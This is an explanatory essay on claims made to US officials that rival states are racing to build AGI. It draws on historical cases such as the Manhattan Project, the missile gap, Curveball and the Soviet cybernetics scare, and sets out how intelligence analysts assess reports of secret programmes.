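# Claims to government officials that a rival state is racing to build AGI

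## What officials are told, and why the Manhattan Project is invoked

Since the 1960s, scientists, companies and advisers have told American officials that a rival state is running a large programme to build thinking machines, and that the United States must pay to keep up. The rival was the Soviet Union in the 1960s and Japan in the 1980s, and it has been China since the 2010s. In 2017 OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, told officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AI, comparing it to the secret American project of 1942 to 1946 that built the atomic bomb.

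In recent versions of the claim, the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and American law does not settle on one. In December 2025 Congress ordered a committee of senior defence officials to assess, among other things, "any pursuit or development" of AGI by adversaries. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI. Two committee members could therefore agree on every fact about China's laboratories and still disagree on whether China is pursuing AGI, because one uses a stricter definition.

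Official vocabulary has since become looser. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The meaning was still unclear after that deadline, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. AI developers mostly use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. Under the order, a federal memo on a rival's "super intelligence" could refer to that or to any other AI, such as software that inspects car parts.

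A race claim is a statement to officials that a rival state is trying to be the first to reach AGI, or an earlier equivalent, and that their own government must respond. Those who make the claim often describe the rival's effort as a crash programme, a state-directed and often secret effort with a single goal, a deadline and exceptional funding. The Manhattan Project is the model. It cost about $1.9 billion through 1945, according to the Brookings Institution's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* (2002), and probably employed around half a million people.

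### The statements inside a race claim

The claim that a rival state is racing to build AGI contains at least six statements, and each can be true or false on its own. Officials usually hear them as one piece of news.

| Statement | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The rival has an AI effort | Papers, laboratories, working systems, budgets |
| The state directs it | Orders and money that decide what researchers work on, beyond subsidies for what firms were doing anyway |
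| It aims at AGI | A stated goal of general ability, with staff and computing power committed to it |
| It is secret | Traces of hidden spending, sites or staff |
| It is close, or ahead | Tested performance, and enough chips and electricity to go further |
| The right response is to pay, or to change a rule | Reasons to think that this particular measure would alter the outcome |

Evidence that a rival has an AI effort is easy to find, since every large economy has one, but it does little to support the other claims in the table. The laboratories may belong to companies that focus on customers and ignore government ministries. The state may direct them towards factory robots or surveillance instead of AGI. They may also be pursuing AGI but be years behind. A claim of secrecy is awkward to assess because a speaker can use it to explain why evidence for the other claims is missing.

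The request at the end concerns the government's own options, so it needs a separate argument. Proving that China is close to AGI does not show that a particular company should get a contract. The same premise can even support opposite requests. One person asks Congress to bar chip sales to China because China is close, and another asks it to allow the sales so that Chinese firms stay dependent on American chips.

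Published industrial plans cause much of the confusion. Governments publish these plans so that firms, banks and local officials will act on them. They are good evidence of what the state wants and may subsidise, but poor evidence of a hidden programme, which could still exist.

An adviser in Beijing could accurately quote three American documents to show that the US government wants to lead in AI and is planning for AGI. An order of January 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Later that year Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science, with an order that describes America as being in a race for global dominance in AI (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). The defence law of December 2025 directs the Pentagon to prepare for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. None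 of the three shows a secret American crash programme to build AGI, so the adviser would need other evidence to claim that one exists.

### Who hears the claim, and what they can give

In Washington a race claim can go to several kinds of listener, and they have different things to offer.

Intelligence agencies can fund research through contracts. They are also the listeners best equipped to check the claim, and if they accept it, others will take it more seriously. Congressional committees control appropriations and write laws, including those on export controls, which limit sales of goods abroad and in AI apply mainly to advanced chips for China. Committee members also repeat race claims to others. *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks warned in June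 2026 that China was eroding America's lead. Advisory commissions have only their own budgets to spend, but they can issue official recommendations, which later speakers can cite as findings.

The White House can do most of this at once. It proposes budgets, directs the departments that lend money and license exports, and can press for lighter regulation, which needs no appropriation. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.

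The heads of AI companies can speak to the president directly. At the end of September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, X and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord with him. At the same meeting they discussed the energy and data centres that the companies want for future models, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). With this access, a claim that a rival state is racing to build AGI can reach the president before any analyst has looked at it, whether or not it is true.

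### The German bomb, 1939 to 1945

Speakers invoke the Manhattan Project partly because it worked, and partly because it too began with a warning about a rival. Calling a foreign effort a Manhattan Project makes most of the claims in the table above at once: that the state directs it, that it has a single goal, that it is secret, and that success would decide a war. Speakers don't have to spell out a response, because listeners already know that Roosevelt responded by starting an American bomb program.

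Roosevelt heard a more modest claim in 1939. On 11 October Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and a friend of the president, briefed him on a letter that Albert Einstein had written in August with the physicist Leo Szilard. The letter explained that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs conceivable. Its evidence about Germany, summarised in the Department of Energy's *August 2, 1939*, was that Germany had stopped selling uranium and that German physicists were doing uranium research. Einstein believed that the German government was supporting this work, and he asked the American government to do likewise. The evidence was thin, but it was appropriate to a request for research. OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)* recounts that Roosevelt worried about the money but was persuaded at breakfast the next day, and that by 19 October he had set up a committee to study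 uranium.

By 1942 both the claim and the request had grown. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote in June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before American bombs would be ready. The historian Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence on Germany. He assumed that German physicists were as able and well informed as his own colleagues. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine but also self-serving, since it was a reason to speed up Compton's own programme.

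Compton correctly assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. But the Germans concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort, more than they could manage in wartime, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They lowered the priority of the work at about the time the Americans moved from research to production. Compton was wrong to think Germany was close to a bomb, but he could not have learned this from what he could see in Chicago.

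Still, American officials had reason to fear a German bomb. Scientists had first split uranium in Germany, in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the leading physicists of the time, had stayed there. According to Wellerstein, the two countries were in similar positions until 1942. Ignoring a real German bomb would have been disastrous. American officials didn't know how far Germany had got, so they assumed the worst. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014), unless they had positive knowledge to the contrary, they assumed that Germany's best scientists were at work with all of German industry behind them, and many believed that Germany might be two years ahead.

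Checking the assumption required an investigation on the ground. The Manhattan Project was so secret that ordinary military intelligence officers could not be told about atomic energy, and would not have known what to look for. In the autumn of 1943 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, therefore proposed a separate unit under General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project. This unit, the Alsos mission, was a small group of soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing armies to find laboratories, papers and people.

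In Italy two physicists told the mission that they had done no atomic work for the Germans, and guessed that a German bomb would have taken at least a decade. In Paris the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory several German scientists had used, believed that the Germans had made little progress. The papers that eventually convinced Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, turned up in Strasbourg in November 1944. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his description of them, years later, as "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind even in reactor research. At the time, according to Wellerstein, Goudsmit had doubts until further investigation confirmed the finding, and Groves was not convinced until his men had secured the German materials and scientists in the spring of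 1945.

In Germany they found two separate groups working on reactors, about 1,100 tons of uranium ore in a salt mine, and a small experimental reactor at Haigerloch that Heisenberg's team had not finished. Wellerstein calls the German work a research programme rather than a production programme. The British held ten of the captured scientists in a country house with hidden microphones and recorded their surprise at the news of Hiroshima.

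The American project had continued, although its original premise had been weakening for more than a year. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy in German scientific publishing and could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, had concluded that the German effort was making no real progress. Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but would not accept this as final while any definite possibility remained. Failing to see a programme does not prove that there is none, and the same difficulty returned in the late 1950s with the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist. But a failed search is still some evidence against a programme. Wellerstein observes that the American project had by then become so big and so detectable that one had to imagine the Germans performing miracles to build a bomb in time for the war. The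 bigger an alleged hidden crash programme is, the harder it is to explain why nobody has found traces of it.

The congressmen who funded the project heard about the doubts late. In February 1944, after the British had reached their conclusion, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few selected congressmen that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". He may have been sincere, since the Americans had not yet satisfied themselves that the British were right. When he briefed some of the congressmen again in June, he spoke of the race in the past tense. Records of both meetings are in a file labelled "Budget and Fiscal". The project spent more in 1944 than in any other year.

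By then the project had other purposes. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime science, had discussed with Roosevelt in June 1943 how the emphasis would shift if the target were Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project to deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled Groves saying over dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When it became evident late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Wellerstein names him as the only scientist at Los Alamos who left. Rotblat later said that the reason colleagues most often gave him for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

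## How intelligence agencies weigh a report of a secret programme

Compton was an excellent physicist, but he had no information about German laboratories when he gave his warning in 1942. Intelligence agencies have a routine for assessing reports like his, which starts with assessing the person who made the report.

In a hypothetical case, the head of an American AI company tells a senator that a rival state has started a secret crash programme to build AGI, and asks for federal help with a new data centre. The senator passes the claim to an intelligence agency.

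An official who looks into such a claim, as one did after OpenAI made its claim in 2017, wants to know how the executive making it found out. The executive may have seen the site himself. More likely, an employee heard about it from a former classmate, who heard about it from someone in a ministry, and "a big AI project" became "an AGI project" in the retelling. The executive's expertise helps a little, because he can judge whether a certain computer could train a leading model, but it gives him no special knowledge of what happens inside a foreign ministry.

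The analyst also asks what the executive gains, in this case a data centre. The claim may still be true, but he might have made it even if it were false. Other people in the chain may have their own motives. A foreign official, for example, may exaggerate his project to impress visitors.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, expects analysts to tell their readers about factors that affect a source's quality. The factors listed in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), which officials usually call ICD 203, include the source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and the possibility of deception.

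Many agencies and armed forces grade intelligence with a letter, which rates the source's past record, and a number, which rates the particular report. British naval intelligence devised this kind of grading during the Second World War, and NATO uses a version of it.

| Letter | The source | Number | The report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
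| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

An E is a worse grade than an F. In the NATO wording that the researcher Valentina Dragos reproduces, an E source "has proved unworthy of any confidence", while an F source has never been used before. The executive gets an F, however famous he is, because he has never given the agency anything. His report might get a 3 if it fits what the agency already knows, or a 6 if the agency has nothing to compare it with. Compton would also have got an F as a source on Germany.

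Analysts grade the source and the information separately because a reliable person can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar can tell the truth. In practice, they find it hard to keep the two grades apart, and mostly give matching pairs, such as A1 or B2. When judging whether to trust a piece of information, they tend to give more weight to the source's grade than to the information's own, which favours sources with a good reputation.

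### Corroboration and other explanations

A report only gets a 1 if another source confirms it independently, and independence is easy to misjudge. Suppose the senator repeats the executive's claim at a hearing, a newspaper covers the hearing, and an advisory commission cites the newspaper. The agency now has four statements from one source. To notice this, someone has to trace each statement back to the person who first made it. A second person with his own access could confirm the claim independently, but a different kind of evidence, such as purchase records for cooling equipment, would be better.

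Analysts also have to ask what else could have produced the same evidence. Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, developed a method for this called "analysis of competing hypotheses", which he described in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Analysts list every explanation they can think of and check each piece of evidence against all of them. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well does not help them choose. They then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour.

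In the executive's case there are at least four explanations. The rival state may have a secret AGI programme. It may have a secret military AI programme with a narrower purpose, such as picking targets. A foreign company may be quietly building a large data centre for its customers. Or somebody may be boasting. A minister's speech promising to lead the world in AI fits all four. A large order for chips rules out mere boasting but fits the other three. If the state took chips from profitable companies and sent them to a site with no customers, the commercial explanation would look weak, though the military one would not. To tell an AGI programme from a military one, the analyst would need to know what the staff were working on.

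ICD 203 requires American analysts to make this search for alternatives. The directive says the search matters most when uncertainty is large or when an unlikely event would have serious results, and a secret AGI programme meets both conditions.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Probability theory can show how much the executive's claim should change the analyst's estimate. The numbers in this example are invented. Before the executive spoke, the analyst thought there was a 5% chance that the rival had a secret AGI programme. An executive who wants funds would have a 60% chance of making the claim if the programme existed, and a 30% chance if it did not, because he would want the funds either way.

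Imagine 1,000 situations like this one. The programme exists in 50 of them, and the claimant speaks up in 30 of those. It does not exist in the other 950, and he speaks up in 285 of those. The analyst therefore hears the claim 315 times, and it is true 30 times:

30 / (30 + 285) ≈ 9.5%

The claim has nearly doubled the probability, but the programme is still very unlikely.

The agency then searches for the programme and finds nothing. If the programme exists, the search comes up empty with probability 0.3. If it does not exist, the search comes up empty with probability 0.95, since even a careful search sometimes raises a false alarm. Of the 30 true claims, 9 survive an empty search. Of the 285 false ones, about 271 do:

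9 / (9 + 271) ≈ 3.2%

The analyst now thinks the programme is less likely than he did before the executive spoke. If the search had found something, the probability would have been about 60% using the same numbers.

The result depends a lot on how easy the programme would be to hide.

| How easy the programme is to hide | Chance that the search misses it | Probability after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
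| Very hard | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Fairly hard, as above | 0.3 | 3.2% |
| Easy | 0.8 | 8.1% |
| Practically invisible | 0.95 | 9.5% |

In the last row, the search would have found nothing whether or not the programme existed, so the probability stays at 9.5%. A speaker who insists that the programme is perfectly hidden is in effect asking the analyst to use that row. Perfect secrecy would explain the lack of evidence, but it gives no reason to raise the estimate.

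The claimant's motive matters because it affects the ratio between 0.6, the probability that he would make the claim if it were true, and 0.3, the probability that he would make it if it were false. If he would ask for money just as often without a programme as with one, his claim carries no information and the probability of a programme stays at 5%. If he would instead lose money by making the claim, and would make it with probability 0.6 if it were true but only 0.03 if it were false, his word alone would raise the probability from 5% to about 51%.

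Miscounting sources can badly distort an estimate. An analyst who treated the executive, the senator, the newspaper and the commission as four independent sources, each as informative as the first, would arrive at 46% instead of 9.5%.

The starting figure of 5% is a guess. An analyst who began at 30% would reach 46% after the claim and 21% after the empty search, so two analysts can disagree even if both calculate correctly. Even a 3% chance of something disastrous can justify a better search, which is cheap. It is a weaker argument for an American crash programme, which is expensive and might alarm the rival into starting its own.

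### Putting the judgement into words

Assessments usually give officials probabilities in words, so ICD 203 defines each term as a range. The terms are "almost no chance" (1 to 5%), "very unlikely" (5 to 20%), "unlikely" (20 to 45%), "roughly even chance" (45 to 55%), "likely" (55 to 80%), "very likely" (80 to 95%) and "almost certain" (95 to 99%). In the example, a secret programme was "very unlikely" after the executive's claim, and there was "almost no chance" of one after the search.

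Analysts may add a confidence level, normally high, moderate or low, to show how good the evidence behind a judgement is. ICD 203 forbids them to put it in the same sentence as the probability, because readers confuse the two. An analyst might write that there is almost no chance the rival has a secret AGI programme, then add in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgement is low because nobody knows how well the rival could hide one.

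The agencies have long struggled to express how confident they are in their judgements. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, tried using percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in the source material, but later dropped the system. The National Intelligence University (2024), the agencies' own college, recounts this history in a paper finished in 2019. By then agencies disagreed about what the three confidence levels required, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most products. Senior officials had complained that they could not follow the levels.

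The paper also argues that probability and confidence are separate ideas, but that some combinations of them make no sense, such as writing that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then claiming only low confidence in that judgement. The same objection applies to the analyst's two sentences about the secret programme. If he doesn't know how easy the programme would be to hide, he can't know that there is almost no chance it exists. He would do better to write that the probability could be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%, depending on how well the rival can hide such a programme.

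ICD 203 also requires analysts to separate what they know from what they assume, and forbids them to shape a judgement to suit a policy. They should name the signs that would change their minds. A company head who tells a senator that a rival state is racing to build AGI has none of these obligations.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American analysts knew that the Soviet Union could build intercontinental missiles, but could not tell how many it had built. It had tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In August 1958 the American agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in operation in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962. These figures described what Soviet industry could produce, but in public debate people treated them as a forecast, and then as evidence of a gap between the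 two countries.

People in both countries had reasons to prefer high numbers. The US Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, and its intelligence staff tended to give the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. His boast was weak evidence for the Air Force's fears because he wanted the Americans to believe it.

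The agencies had few spies who could check reports of secret Soviet weapons programmes. Smith explains in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* that Soviet controls on movement and on contact with foreigners kept spies from reaching weapons designers and remote test sites. The CIA therefore turned to aircraft and satellites. U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union from 1956 and found no deployed intercontinental missiles, but they covered too little of the country to rule them out. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined.

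In June 1961 US intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 intercontinental missile launchers. In September, after seeing more satellite photographs, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 and expected no marked increase in the following months. Reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, also supported a lower figure. Even the new estimate was probably too high. The Soviet Union was behind the United States and had only a handful of launch pads for its first intercontinental missile. That missile was difficult to deploy, and the Soviets were waiting for better models.

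The analysts had been right that Soviet engineers could have built more missiles, but wrong about what the Soviet leadership would choose to do. *Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (1962), a review by the United States Intelligence Board, which coordinated the agencies, described a habit that leads to such mistakes. When analysts lacked information about a Soviet activity, they frequently reasoned from what Americans had done in the same field. Compton had reasoned the same way about German physicists. The Board accepted that analysts sometimes had no alternative, but warned that the results could be "false or misleading".

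Agreement among the agencies did not make an estimate reliable. Smith finds no dissent in a 1959 estimate of Soviet missile and space capabilities. By October 1964 the agencies were arguing over how many launch sites the Soviets had and what their missiles could do. Smith thinks this was mainly because they had more data to interpret than in 1959.

### Curveball

Four decades later, the agencies relied on one man for most of what they believed about a secret weapons programme. He was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had arrived in Germany in 1999 seeking asylum. He told German intelligence that he had worked on trucks that Iraq had converted into mobile biological weapons laboratories. The DIA gave him the code name Curveball.

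The Germans passed on what he said but did not let the Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA circulated nearly 100 reports based on his account. In October 2002 the agencies stated in a joint estimate on Iraq that Baghdad had mobile facilities for making biological agents, and expressed high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. The National Intelligence University lists this estimate among those that used confidence levels without explaining them. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the United Nations Security Council, and the invasion of Iraq began the next month. Investigators found no such laboratories.

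In March 2005, a presidential commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb concluded that Curveball was a fabricator and that virtually all the intelligence on the mobile laboratories had come from him. Three other sources had seemed to support him. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that one of them was also a fabricator, but nobody withdrew that source's earlier report, and it went into the October estimate. Another retracted his story after the war. The DIA had not checked whether Curveball was telling the truth, because it regarded that as the Germans' job.

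Nearly 100 reports from one man are little better evidence of his honesty than the first one was. They can show whether his story is consistent and detailed, but a good liar's story can be both. Under NATO's grading he should have started as an F, which means that a source's reliability cannot be judged. But he must have looked like a source with a track record to analysts who saw a long series of technical reports.

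His story was also hard to disprove with a search. A laboratory on a truck can move before the inspectors arrive, so analysts could explain away an empty site. The commission found that analysts had in effect shifted the burden of proof by wanting evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. The agencies started with a high estimate because they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991 and didn't want to repeat the mistake. But an analyst who starts with a high estimate and dismisses every empty search will keep that estimate whether or not the weapons exist.

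In the autumn of 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, a German official told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be making things up. CIA officers later disagreed about how far up the warning went. The CIA didn't question Curveball until 2004, when it found that his account didn't hold up and withdrew his reports. In 2011 he said he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein.

Congress responded before the commission had finished, with a 2004 law requiring regular reviews of whether the agencies' products properly expressed uncertainty. The first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

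### What a secret AGI programme would leave behind

Satellites found the Soviet missile sites because missiles need launch pads, which are harder to hide than a truck in a garage. A secret AGI programme would be easier to hide than a launch pad but probably much harder to hide than a truck, because training large AI models takes many chips and a lot of electricity.

Most of the research on how to find such a programme is about checking whether states are complying with a treaty to limit AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for training AI, at about 130 megawatts, roughly the average use of 100,000 American homes. By one estimate it cites, the world had only about 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts, so an agency could look at every large one. Analysts can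 also trace the electricity supply by studying power grids and looking for generators that serve a single site.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres use many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records and public statements could reveal a hidden one. Satellite images could also help, including infrared images of heat, and social media posts or local news might show a construction site. The paper also recommends inspecting suspect sites, but a rival state that has signed no agreement will not let inspectors in. Intelligence agencies then have to work from a distance or recruit someone inside.

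Researchers' behaviour can also be evidence of a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb, and he was right. An agency could watch for leading AI researchers who stop publishing, disappear from conferences or move to a town with no known laboratory. A lack of publications is weaker evidence in AI today than it was in physics then, because companies in every country keep their best methods from competitors. It would be stronger evidence if dozens of researchers from different companies stopped publishing at the same time.

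An intelligence agency can use published papers only if somebody reads them. In 1962 the United States Intelligence Board estimated that about half of some 3.5 million available pages of Soviet-bloc literature had intelligence value, and that translators were getting through 300,000 pages a year, so it wanted faster work on machine translation. Translation is now quick and cheap, and the harder task is deciding which papers matter.

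A determined state could still hide a lot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state might be able to power a large site without drawing on the grid. Methods that detect underground construction may not be able to distinguish a data centre from a tunnel built for another purpose. A state could also try to build on the seabed, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal such a site. Before that paper, researchers had not seriously investigated the question, and it was unclear whether anyone could build underwater at the scale frontier models need.

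The simplest way to hide an AGI programme is probably to run it in a data centre that everyone knows about. From above, a building that trains a customer-service chatbot looks the same as one that trains a candidate for AGI, and a company can switch from one to the other without new construction. Physical traces are therefore good evidence of how much compute a country has but weak evidence of what the compute is for. To learn its purpose, an agency needs documents, intercepted messages or people who work there.

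A small team with a much more efficient method would be the hardest to detect, since it might not need an unusual amount of compute. But such a team would not resemble the Manhattan Project. A programme on that scale belongs near the top row of the table above, where a search that finds nothing nearly rules it out.

### Who has the task of looking

American agencies have received several differing sets of instructions about foreign AI since 2024. President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, of October 2024, made rivals' operations against the American AI industry a top priority for intelligence collection. It also required agencies to give AI developers timely information on threats to their security. These instructions focus much more on possible Chinese theft from American laboratories than on what Chinese laboratories are building.

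The AI Action Plan that the Trump administration published in July 2025 calls on intelligence agencies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. It asks them to work with the White House, the Department of Energy and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The Department of Energy is a sensible partner because it runs some of the world's largest supercomputers and knows what they need. The plan also asks the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to keep comparing how far American and foreign security services have adopted AI.

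The defence law of December 2025 created a Pentagon committee on adversaries' pursuit of AGI, which is due to report to Congress at the end of January 2027. The law's intelligence provisions direct the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications and protects government networks, to write guidance on preventing the theft of advanced AI.

A question about a secret Chinese AGI programme could therefore go to the CIA, the Pentagon committee or the group around the Department of Energy, and each might use its own definition. They may also see different evidence. For example, an analyst who follows chip smuggling may never see the report from someone who knows the ministry. When the United States Intelligence Board reviewed scientific intelligence in 1962, staff frequently complained that secrecy between compartments hindered collection and analysis.

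### The CIA's briefings to American AI companies

On 8 December 2026 the Washington Post reported that the CIA was giving leading American AI companies top-secret intelligence and analysis on China's AI work to help them keep their lead over China. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes the newspaper as saying that the briefings "appear to break with a long-standing policy" against giving American firms foreign trade secrets.

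*The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on China's AI* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that one current and two former officials confirmed the briefing programme. One of the former officials described a new CIA unit that runs it. Two of the three officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company as recipients. The Post could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is. The CIA declined to comment, and the companies either declined or did not respond. The current official said that Congress knew about the programme. *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Post disclosed its content partnership with OpenAI.

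The briefings reportedly cover where China is advancing, where it is struggling and which American technologies its spies are after. American agencies have long warned companies about spies, and the 2024 memorandum called for more such warnings. Telling a company where its foreign competitors are stuck is different because the company could use the information to decide what to research.

For decades, American presidents had avoided using intelligence to help particular companies. They thought that spy agencies should protect the country, not individual businesses, and that giving secrets to a few chosen firms would distort the market. In 2014 President Obama banned intelligence collection meant to advantage American companies, and President Biden's 2022 order on electronic surveillance repeated that this was "not a legitimate objective". The CIA would not explain how the briefings for AI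 companies fit with that order. There is a Cold War precedent for sharing secrets with companies. According to TechSpot, the CIA stole Soviet weapons plans and gave them to American defence contractors. But those contractors were building weapons for the government, while AI companies sell mainly to the public and compete with firms that may get no briefing.

The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused American intelligence agencies of having "mischaracterized competition as a security issue" and of stealing trade secrets. Chinese officials can now cite a news report when arguing that American AI companies work for the American state.

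The head of a briefed company may know something about China's laboratories that Compton never knew about Germany's, so his claims about a race deserve more weight. But he still wants his data centre or lighter regulation. He can repeat the alarming parts of a briefing and leave out where China is struggling, and because the material is secret, hardly anyone outside can correct him. The briefings also give the CIA a new temptation to overstate China's progress. Companies that value the briefings may speak up for the unit and its budget, and they are likely to value them more if China seems close behind.

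Claims also become harder to corroborate when the CIA shares them with AI companies. A senator may hear from the CIA that China is making progress, and a week later hear the same from the head of an AI company, who learned it from the CIA but can't say so. It will sound like a second opinion from industry. The CIA could also mistake its own claim for new evidence if a company later repeats it as its own impression of China. To avoid that, the agency would need to record what it told each company and check new tips against that record.

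## The Soviet cybernetics alarm of 1962 to 1966

The warning about Soviet cybernetics that reached President Kennedy in 1962 started with a CIA analyst. In the early 1960s the CIA had no American AI companies to brief, and no company was asking the US government for help against a foreign rival in thinking machines.

Cybernetics is the study of how animals, machines and organisations use information to control what they do. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched the field with a book in 1948. Its central idea is feedback, as when a body that gets too hot sweats until it cools down. Kurek's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that turns when it hits a wall. Soviet scientists stretched the word "cybernetics" to cover fields from genetics to economic planning, including the research that Americans called artificial intelligence.

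### From banned book to party programme

At first the Soviet press condemned cybernetics. In May 1950 Boris Agapov, the science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, mocked the American fascination with "thinking machines". According to the historian Slava Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), Agapov had not read Wiener's book and relied on an issue of *Time* with a computer on the cover. Other writers treated his article as an official signal and repeated its accusations, and Soviet libraries withdrew the book.

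The Soviet military was building computers in secret. Scientists used one of them, the Strela, to help design the hydrogen bomb. After Stalin died in 1953, scientists who had done such work had enough standing to defend cybernetics, and in August 1955 three of them did so in a philosophy journal that had previously attacked it. In 1961 the Communist Party's new programme named cybernetics among the sciences that would help to build communism. Newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism".

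In 1952 the press gave the impression that the Soviet Union was rejecting computers, when in fact its military was paying for them. Ten years later, press coverage wrongly suggested that the Soviet government was about to run the country with computers.

The most ambitious idea was to use computers to run the economy. In October 1961, just before the congress that adopted the party programme, the Academy of Sciences published a volume called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. One contributor, Anatolii Kitov, described the whole economy as a system of control loops. He and others wanted regional computer centres to collect data from factories and farms, and a national network to link the centres. Planners could then see results as they came in and adjust the plan, much as a thermostat adjusts a boiler.

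A planned economy produces far more information than its planners can handle. CIA analysts worried that computers could handle it, and that the Soviet Union might then grow much faster than the West. The agency set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics. *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet*, an earlier essay by Gerovitch (Baltic Worlds, 2009), quotes a CIA task force that expected productivity gains large enough to disrupt world markets. Other CIA staff thought that the Soviets meant to use cybernetics to shape society and raise a "New Communist Man".

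### Five days in October

On 15 October 1962 John J. Ford, who led the CIA's task force on Soviet cybernetics, gave an informal talk at the home of Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, was in the audience. The talk was well received until news arrived that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba.

Two days later Ford sent a summary of his unfinished talk to Arthur Schlesinger, a special assistant to the president. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on Soviet cybernetics. He said the communist countries had a joint programme to win the Cold War with cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy" for it.

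On 20 October, at the height of the missile crisis, Schlesinger passed the warning to Robert Kennedy. He wrote that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviets a tremendous advantage. By 1970, he warned, they might have a radically new production technology in which "self-teaching computers" managed whole industries by closed-loop control, adjusting the machinery without waiting for a human operator. He concluded that "we are finished" if the Americans went on neglecting cybernetics.

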